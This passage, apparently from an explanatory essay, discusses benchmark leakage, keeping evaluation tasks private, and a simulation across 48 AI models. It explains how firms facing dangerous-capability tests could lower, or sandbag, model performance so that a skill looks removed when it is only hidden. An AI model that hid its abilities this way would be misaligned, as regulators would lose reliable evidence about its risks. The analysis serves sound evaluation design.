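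An evaluator can partly escape this trade-off by adding tasks it had missed, for example after users report failures. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 AI models on a large set of exam questions. The harm from leakage kept growing when the evaluator added no tasks, but rose and then fell when it did. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default. Faster updating may be hard, since HELM, a well-known set of tests, added only about twenty benchmarks in five years. Private tests also make it harder for the public to check the evaluator.

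The theory suits safety evaluations better than tests of dangerous abilities. If the score measures how often a model refuses criminal requests, a firm that can't predict the requests has to train the model to refuse them broadly, which is what the regulator wants. If the score measures skill at breaking into networks, the firm wants a low score, and unpredictable tasks give it a reason to lower the model's performance on all tasks of that kind. The regulator can't tell from randomly selected tasks whether the firm has removed the skill, which would make the model safer, or only hidden it.

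Randomised tasks would therefore help most with Brill, whose high score may come partly from memory. For Arden, the regulator needs someone else to try the break-ins with better tools. Telling both firms how to label their doubts would solve neither problem. The regulator can be cautious without a tilt by accepting "inconclusive" as an honest answer and withholding approval until better evidence arrives.
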